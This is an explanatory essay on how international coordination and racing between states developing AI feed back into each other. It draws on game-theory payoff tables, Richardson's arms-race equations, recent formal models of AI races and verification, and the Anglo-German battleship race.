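# Coordination traps between states developing AI: how international coordination and racing feed back into each other

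## What the feedback loop is and when it becomes a trap

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government agreed to develop AI more slowly. Several heads of American AI companies had asked for a slowdown that month, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping resisted it, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

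Coordination between states on AI can make it safer for each of them not to race, but racing can destroy the means of coordinating. When this feedback favours racing, it can end in a coordination trap, in which all sides race even though all would prefer joint restraint, and none can gain by restraining itself alone.

### Coordination, capacity and racing

Coordination is whatever states do jointly or by agreement about AI, such as talks, shared rules, notifications and limits. It is easy to observe because governments usually announce it, as when officials meet on a published date or two leaders endorse the same rule.

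Coordination capacity is what states already have in place that makes the next agreement possible: channels, inspection methods, trained staff, shared measurements, and grounds for expecting the other side to comply. Signs of it include a named office that answers when a foreign government calls, and an AI model test that both governments run and whose result both accept. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in September that most governments have no department for AI, ABP Live reported, which leaves it unclear whom another state should contact. By mid-November, Washington and Beijing had an agreement but little visible coordination capacity. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert.

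Racing intensity is how far fear of a rival makes a state put speed before caution. It shows in government spending on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), secrecy, faster releases, and measures to slow the rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) base their definition of a race on similar behaviour. They describe a racing state as one that avoids any rule that would slow its own developers and tries to hold back its competitor's. The goal of such a race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They judged in 2025 that no such race was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models for anyone to download.

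All of these signs can have other causes. A company may release a model early to win customers, and a laboratory may keep secrets from criminals. Leaders sometimes state their motives, which helps identify the cause. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, named China as the competitor, and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

### Four links

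Suppose two states begin with something small, say a promise to warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm abroad.

*Coordination builds capacity.* To keep the promise, each side has to appoint people, decide what counts as serious, and test the line. After a year, the people on both ends know each other and have a record of which warnings arrived and which did not. A government can, however, sign the agreement and appoint nobody.

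*Capacity lowers the fear that the rival will cheat.* The main danger to a state that holds back is breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restrain itself. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, whether a party is keeping its word. It reduces the fear of breakout by leaving a response window, the time between detecting a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the general argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will never turn aggressive, he wrote, but it eases present worries and gives warning of later dangers, which can be enough to make cooperation feasible now.

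This link is probably the most open to doubt for AI. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear facilities are observable and serve a narrow purpose, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets to learn anything useful.

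*Less fear means less racing.* Jervis argued that states that could survive being cheated have time to respond, so they need not match a rival's every move. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Learning that a rival is honest can slow a government that races out of fear, but not one that races because it wants the prize.

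*Less racing makes the next agreement easier.* States in less of a hurry have fewer secrets to guard, so they risk less by allowing inspection. They also alarm others less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that refrains from racing to develop AI makes its opponent less likely to race, because it removes the opponent's apparent reason to. After promising to send warnings, the two states might agree on common tests, and then on limits.

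### The links in reverse

Racing works on the same links in the opposite direction, starting with secrecy. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists concealment and deception among the ways to protect an AI project from a rival's sabotage or attack. Hiding a data centre from attackers also hides it from inspectors. A racing state then has reason to stop exchanging researchers and openly publishing models, because these practices let states learn how far others have got. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took both practices as signs that no race was on.

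The rewards for cheating also grow. If leaders believe that the first state to reach a certain level of AI could dominate all the others, even a small breach of an agreement becomes very valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would bring such dominance, partly because rivals could steal or copy the leading model. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

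Faster development also gives governments less time to respond to cheating. A government that once could wait for clear evidence now has to act on an ambiguous sign that may be false.

Domestic interests can also make cooperation harder. Jervis observed that where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves, cooperation becomes especially hard even for states that are content with what they have. Chip makers, laboratories and ministries could have the same effect in AI, but not all the American companies that profit from the race lobby for it. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported a coordinated slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

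Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, disputes that racing must make matters worse. She sees the danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's progress, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and give rivals a common understanding of the risks. Her argument depends on the race staying transparent, but the collection's editors note that competitive pressure may make states stop showing each other what they have.

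The sequence can run either way because each link amplifies whatever reaches it. Engineers call this positive feedback, whether the results are good or bad. A little trust or suspicion creates the conditions for more of the same, so two pairs of states with similar interests can end up with very different levels of trust after starting with only slightly different ones. The feedback may also be stronger in one direction than the other. Mueller warns that racing hard can make reassurance more difficult, while restraint will not necessarily improve a rival's impressions much. If so, states can lose the capacity to coordinate faster than they can rebuild it.

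The feedback loop doesn't have to operate at all, since it stops if any one link fails. A stalled loop would look much like the autumn of 2026. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and in the same week Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

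### The security dilemma

Jervis uses the security dilemma to explain why states that want only to be safe might start racing each other. Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state that arms itself cannot prove that it will use the arms only for defence. Even if its present leaders mean no harm, they cannot bind their successors.

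A proposal for restraint can set off the same reaction. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development. He had also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on technology exports to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook", as NDTV Profit reported in *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei offered the plan as a safety measure, but from Beijing it looked like a way to hold China down.

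Jervis thought the dilemma is at its worst when leaders do not know they are in it. A government that is sure of its own peaceful intentions assumes its rival is sure of them too, and so takes any objection as proof of hostility. He cites a 1903 memorandum in which the British army compared what would happen if Britain alone built a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia alone did, and if both did. The army concluded that Britain should build, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would.

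States can also make the opposite mistake of treating an expansionist rival as a frightened one, and this may do more harm. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to reassure him. Advice drawn from the security dilemma suits a frightened rival but is dangerous with an expansionist one, and the two can look alike from outside.

### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

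Game theory distinguishes two situations that can end with everyone racing, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Similarly, a state in a stag hunt does best to restrain itself if its rival does the same, and to race if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best to race whatever its rival does, even though both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing.

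The numbers below are illustrative and measure nothing. They show what one state gets from each combination, and the rival faces the same table.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both states restrain themselves and one where both race. In either equilibrium, neither state gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the trap because each state gets 2 when it could get 4 under joint restraint, but a state that stops alone drops to 0.

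Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is between 1/2 and 2/3, the state does better on average by racing, even if it prefers joint restraint and thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

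Because of this threshold, a small difference in the states' initial confidence in each other can change the outcome. If each of two states puts the chance of the other's restraint at 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 to each and racing 2.7. Both hold back and get 4 each, and seeing the other's restraint makes each more confident. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 each, and seeing the other race confirms each state's doubts.

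An early-warning system would keep a breakout from catching the state unprepared. If this raises its worst payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. The state that is 60% confident its rival will hold back now does better by holding back too (2.8 against 2.6), although its opinion of the rival has not changed. Capacity therefore affects the loop by lowering the confidence a state needs before it holds back. Greater awareness of the dangers of racing can also lower the threshold. If the worst payoff stays at 0 but the value of joint racing falls from 2 to 1, the threshold is again 1/2.

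A larger payoff for racing alone raises the threshold instead. In the original table, increasing that payoff from 3 to 3.5 raises the threshold to 4/5. At 5, racing beats restraint whether the rival holds back (5 to 4) or races (2 to 0), so restraint is never the better choice, whatever a state believes about its rival, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The early-warning system doesn't change this, because it raises the payoff for restraint against a racing rival only to 1, which is still less than the 2 from racing. Credible assurance is enough to get both states out of the trap in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma either the payoffs have to change or the states have to expect to meet repeatedly, which Jervis says lets the game be analysed much like a stag hunt.

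He also recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. A state that cheats on one small step gains little and puts all the later steps at risk, while its victim loses little and learns that the other state is willing to cheat. The benefit comes from having a series, not from smaller stakes in a single round, because dividing every number in the table by ten leaves the threshold at 2/3.

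Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the view they oppose, that states developing AI face a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for restraint alone and 2 for joint racing. They cut the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with those numbers racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival, and better against a racing one, so any doubt that the rival will show restraint favours racing. Any further cut in the payoff for racing alone would turn the game into a stag hunt. They also argue that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the rival does.

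The best choice changes again if joint racing is even worse than losing, as it might be for someone who expects a race to end in human extinction. If racing alone is still worth 5 and restraint alone 0, but joint racing is worth −1, restraint is the better choice only when the rival is *less* than 1/2 likely to hold back. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. Fear of AI is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and in a state that wants the prize badly enough, it can produce brinkmanship.

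### Which way causation runs

In the loop, agreements build capacity, and capacity reduces racing. The main rival explanation is that states may sign agreements because their rivalry has already cooled, or because the limits require no sacrifice, and the calm that follows would have come anyway. Jervis's 1978 article itself offers some support for this. It attributes détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, partly to a change of mind among American decision-makers, most of whom had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack. Such a change could produce both treaties and restraint without either causing the other. Realists and neoliberals, two schools of international relations, have also long disagreed about how much institutions matter, as Jervis describes in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*.

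The American account of the November agreement fits the rival explanation fairly well. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If an agreement requires neither side to slow down, its survival is little evidence of whether agreements reduce racing.

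Timing can help separate the two explanations. If spending and secrecy fell before the signing, the agreement did not start the fall. A souring of relations is a more telling test, because under the rival explanation inspections and limits should collapse along with the goodwill that produced them. If they hold, and if officials use a channel built for one purpose to settle a later dispute, then capacity has some effect of its own. A comparison with similar rivals that signed no agreement would be better evidence still, but such cases are rare.

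## What mathematical models of races and agreements show

In a race, each state repeatedly checks what the other has built and adds to its own stock. A two-by-two table leaves out this repetition because it gives each state a single choice. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the repeated buildup while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model was not widely read until 1960, after his death, according to Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020).

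### Reaction and runaway

Richardson described two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms grow. In the upper equation, the term *ky* means that the country adds arms faster the more its rival has, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term *ax* slows this growth, since a larger arsenal costs more to maintain and wearies the people who pay for it. The constant *g* is the country's grievance, which would make it arm even against a rival with no weapons. A contented country has a negative *g*. In the lower equation, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same parts for the rival.

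Arms settle at a steady level if *ab* is greater than *kl*. If one country adds a unit of arms, its rival ends up with *l/b* more units, and the first country answers each of those with *k/a* more of its own, or *kl/ab* units in total. Each round of increases is therefore *kl/ab* times the size of the last, so the race dies down if *kl* is smaller than *ab*, while the increases keep growing if *kl* is larger.

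For two identical countries with *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 1 and *k* = *l*, arms on each side settle at 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. That level is 2 when *k* = 0.5 and 10 when *k* = 0.9. When *k* = 1.1, arms grow without limit. The last two cases are hard to tell apart early on. If both countries start with no arms, each has 0.95 units after one unit of time when *k* = 0.9, and 1.05 when *k* = 1.1. After ten units of time, the levels are 6.3 and 17.2.

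Richardson's model has no term for coordination capacity, but it fits most naturally as anything that lowers *k*. Suppose a government adds 0.7 units of arms for every unit it believes its rival has. Without inspections, it assumes the rival is hiding one unit for every two it shows, so it adds 1.05 units for each one it sees. If both governments do this, their arms grow without limit. Inspectors who can rule out hidden arms bring *k* back to 0.7, and arms settle at 3.3.

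Halving the grievances *g* and *h* when *k* is 0.9 halves the final level of arms, from 10 to 5, but when *k* is 1.1 it only slows the growth. Arms can even grow without limit when neither country has any quarrel with the other. If *g* = *h* = −1 and *k* = 1.1, the balance point is 10 units each. Above that point arms keep growing, and below it they fall, continuing past zero. Richardson subtracted a country's exports to its rival from its defence budget, so a negative level of arms means that the exports exceed the budget. The same two countries can therefore end in a race or in cooperation, depending on their starting levels of arms. According to the Florida State University lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, he suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness.

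Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points lay almost on a straight line, with a slope that implied a runaway race.

The line rests on only four points, and other processes could have produced it. Smith points out that exponential growth can also come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. He reports that most surveys of later statistical work find limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The problem is worse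 for AI, because commercial demand could drive up spending on both sides even if neither government was responding to the other.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas later models mostly describe the choices people would make after thinking.

### What rivals learn about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. Danger rises with the enmity between teams, usually with their number, and with how much they know about capabilities. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

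That last result would count against the hope that transparency calms a race, but it depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. With their formula, a lead of half a unit wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 10.

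Publishing each state's capability then has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear. Einstein, for example, later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. States that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically. On balance, a race in which everyone's capability is public is less dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive.

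Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement will probably also learn how advanced its AI is. That may do no harm if the agreement holds. But if it collapses between two evenly matched states that both believe a small lead will be decisive, each will race harder because it knows how close the other is.

### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models the choice between speed and caution with four numbers. Each of two countries picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff *A* and the other gets *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country still succeeds with probability *w*, which is less than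 one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both payoffs by *c* to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *w*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* exceeds the gain, joint restraint is also an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in either case, because a country whose rival is accelerating loses *c* whatever it does and can still improve its chance of coming first by accelerating too.

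Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *w* is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains a country 1.2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a stag hunt if *c* is 2. The confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint is the gain divided by *c*, which is 60% when *c* is 2 and 30% when *c* is 4.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a second reckless project adds no danger to the first. If two were substantially riskier than one, a country might do better to hold back even when its rival accelerates, and mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results.

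In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, a strategy called a grim trigger. A country that breaks the agreement then has a head start for only one round before its rival joins in, but it still faces the full cost of the race that follows. If the smaller returns are the same at either pace, restraint holds when *c* is greater than the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a gain of 1.2 and *c* = 1, the numbers that produced a prisoner's dilemma in the single round, restraint holds as long as that chance is below five in six.

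A round in the repeated game represents the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. The threat of a response is strong if this takes a month, because AGI is unlikely to arrive in the meantime, but weaker if it takes three years, because the rival may already have won. Verification matters because it shortens the round. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, but the model leaves this out because it keeps the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round.

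Repeating a game doesn't always make cooperation more likely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, models the United States and China with sabotage among their options. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition fiercer, as do the prospect of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, questions whether sabotage is a realistic option. It considers a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and argues that the threat is not credible because neither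 country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad a catastrophe from superintelligence would have to be before restraint served a state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. (One of the colleagues, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the case against racing to AGI.) In their model, a state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

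For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for the harm from losing control, measured relative to the benefit of winning safely. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times the benefit, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and the outcome depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that sprints is then less certain to win. When one state is well ahead, a fourth pattern can appear, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

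So a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if its leaders are afraid enough of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, and cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since. But the letter and the polls reflect the fears of researchers and the public, and it is national leaders who would decide whether to pause.

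### Pacing without a treaty

In the earlier models, danger depends on how recklessly a state behaves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it depends on how far AI has advanced beyond the means to control it. The players in this model are two profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results "might" also apply to competition between the United States and China.

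Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *s*, slower than a firm at full speed. Disaster is impossible while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms gain if they advance together.

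A firm can race throughout, or it can pace, which for two firms level with the safety threshold means moving along it at speed *s*. If one firm is slightly ahead, it can hold to the threshold while the other catches up. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the disaster hazard in one number, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk. They find three ranges:

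| Disaster hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *s*)(α − β) | The firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *s*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Profits grow 0.5 faster when both firms race than when both pace, so if the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger and both prefer to race. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's own growth by 1, so it makes sense only if the hazard exceeds 1.

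In the lowest range, the firms race because they prefer to, though society may not, since they count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The coordination trap lies in the middle range, between the cutoffs, where both firms would rather pace but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down while its rival catches up. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so the leader races.

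If the formulas do apply to states, rivalry widens the trap. A state that cares mostly about its relative position loses from its rival's progress nearly as much as it gains from its own, so its β is almost as large as its α. The lower cutoff then falls towards zero while the upper one stays where it is. Such states would be better off pacing together at almost any level of danger, but could still end up racing.

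Greater danger, more patience and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress does so because a firm that keeps to a fast-moving threshold gives up little growth. Whether fast enough safety progress can rule out the race depends on how danger increases past the threshold. If danger rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium survives however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed, unless the danger rises steeply enough with distance. Racers pull away from the threshold more slowly as *s* approaches 1, so the gain from racing and the danger it adds shrink together. If crossing the threshold brings a fixed jump in danger, the jump stays the same size while the gain from racing shrinks, so fast enough safety progress does rule out the race.

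Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm can therefore develop at full speed in secret, and by the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a permanent lead. If the hazard is in the middle range and has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

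Their formula gives the longest delay that pacing can withstand. With the same α, β and *s*, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that jumps to a constant level above the threshold, this limit is about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and only about 0.2 at a hazard of 0.7. An arrangement can therefore tolerate less secrecy when the technology is less dangerous. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

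Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator who works inside the company. Between states, verification serves this purpose, but it costs money and needs both sides' consent.

### Paying for verification

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether a pause is worth the cost of monitoring it. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause frontier development and continue safety research. Either could secretly break out of the agreement, so both pay for monitoring to deter this.

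The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which at first supply 81% of its progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to absorb and its progress slows. Although it is six months behind, it would therefore need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still, and this is the leader's response window at the start of the pause.

The window then shrinks, even if nobody cheats. In the model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause and their computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each has 16 times as much as at the start. Research speeds up by less than that, but a secret programme launched in month 24 would still run four times as fast as one launched on the first day at the same level of capability. The leader's frozen systems are as far ahead as before, but the follower could now catch up in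 5.74 months.

Deterrence depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan assigns a payoff of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to an undetected breakout, 1.0 to an open race and 0.6 to waiting while the rival advances. A country caught in time falls back to the open race and gets 1.0. Once the chance of being caught within the window reaches 32%, cheating is worth no more on average than the 2.5 from compliance. A fairly low chance of detection is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat, even though about two in three attempts would still succeed.

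The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach the 32% needed to deter a breakout. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because restraint is worth only 1.5 more to each than an open race. At Gan's assumed price, the required monitoring costs exactly 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. By month 24, the required monitoring would cost each country 1.8, so both would rather race.

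| Terms of the agreement | Shortest workable window (months) | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 5.44 | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Month 31.8 in the table marks the point where the game stops applying, not a breakdown of the agreement. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so from month 31.8 on, development would restart before a secret programme could catch up. When monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a longer window than the 12 months available on the first day.

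A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. More evenly matched countries also have less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and does not need to absorb the leader's discoveries could catch up 4.4 months from the start, which is too soon for any agreement at the baseline price.

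Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, and the dates are sensitive to them. The 2.5 and 1.0 figures are based on a 10% risk of catastrophe under restraint and 40% in an open race. In the scenario behind the physical side of the model, a race carries an 80% risk. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race that would probably be fatal, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation is then workable only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, restraint gains so little that the agreement lasts about three days. The model also counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might carry away.

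The shrinking window is less sensitive to the model's assumptions. It follows from growing computing power and appears in every variant that has a window at all. A standard for detecting cheating that is set on the first day would therefore be too slow later. This matters for long pauses, such as the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposed verified agreement between the United States and China. Monitoring also never rules out mutual racing, which remains an equilibrium throughout, even in the months when cooperation is viable.

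### What the models hold fixed

Almost all these models have two players. Only Armstrong and colleagues model more than two teams, and in most of their cases extra teams add to the danger. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that a government facing an election every four years may put staying in office ahead of the country's long-term interests.

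The payoffs are also inputs to the models. Nobody has measured what a first mover would gain or how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, so researchers can use the models to work out what follows from leaders' beliefs, but not what those beliefs are. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. If one government thinks it is in a stag hunt and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, assurances will work only on the first.

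The most important omission for the feedback loop is that capacity can grow with use and decay without it. In Gan's model, a unit of monitoring costs the same in month 24 as on the first day. Real inspectors get better with practice, and the two sides settle what counts as a chip. If practice lowered the cost by about a sixth over those two years, from 27 to 22.5 in Gan's units, cooperation would still be affordable in month 24. An agreement would then help itself last longer, though it could end sooner if budget cuts or a diplomatic quarrel sent the inspectors home and their skills were lost.

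Richardson's equations show how much this could matter. The two countries in the earlier example react with a *k* of 0.7 when they have inspections and 1.05 when they don't. Suppose they also admit inspectors only while each side has fewer than 5 units of arms. With inspections, each side's arms settle at 3.3 units and the inspectors stay. If inspections stop, arms start to climb and pass 5 units after about 1.4 units of time. If the inspectors return before then, arms fall back to 3.3. Otherwise, the countries no longer let them in and arms grow without limit, even though the countries' grievances haven't changed.

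The limit of 5 and both values of *k* are invented. To estimate them, we would need to know how quickly inspection and contact build capacity between real rivals, and how quickly that capacity declines when inspection and contact stop.

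## Battleships: the Anglo-German race and the Washington Naval Treaty

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1906 until the First World War and never agreed on a limit. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on one, and for almost fifteen years they started hardly any new battleships. No country inspected another's dockyards in either case, so better inspection cannot explain why the second attempt worked.

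### Dreadnoughts and navy laws

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of Germany's Imperial Naval Office in 1897, persuaded the German parliament, the Reichstag, to fix the size of the fleet by law so that he wouldn't have to argue for money every year. The law of 1900 provided for 38 battleships. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest and most heavily armed warships) for every three British ones, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article by the historian Dirk Bönker in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Such a fleet would have a reasonable chance of winning in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power rather than risk fighting it.

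Germany armed partly out of fear, but Tirpitz meant the fleet to extract concessions as well as to deter. Britain imported more than half its food, so it could not ignore a strong fleet near its shores.

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns and outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Ships of the new type became known as dreadnoughts. Older battleships were worth much less after this, so Germany could compete without first making up Britain's lead in them. Germany passed a law in 1906 to build three large ships a year, and another in 1908 that raised the rate to four for the next four years.

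The History Learning Site gives yearly figures for dreadnought battleships, apparently by date of launch. They leave out battle cruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour.

| Year | British | German | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
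| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 |

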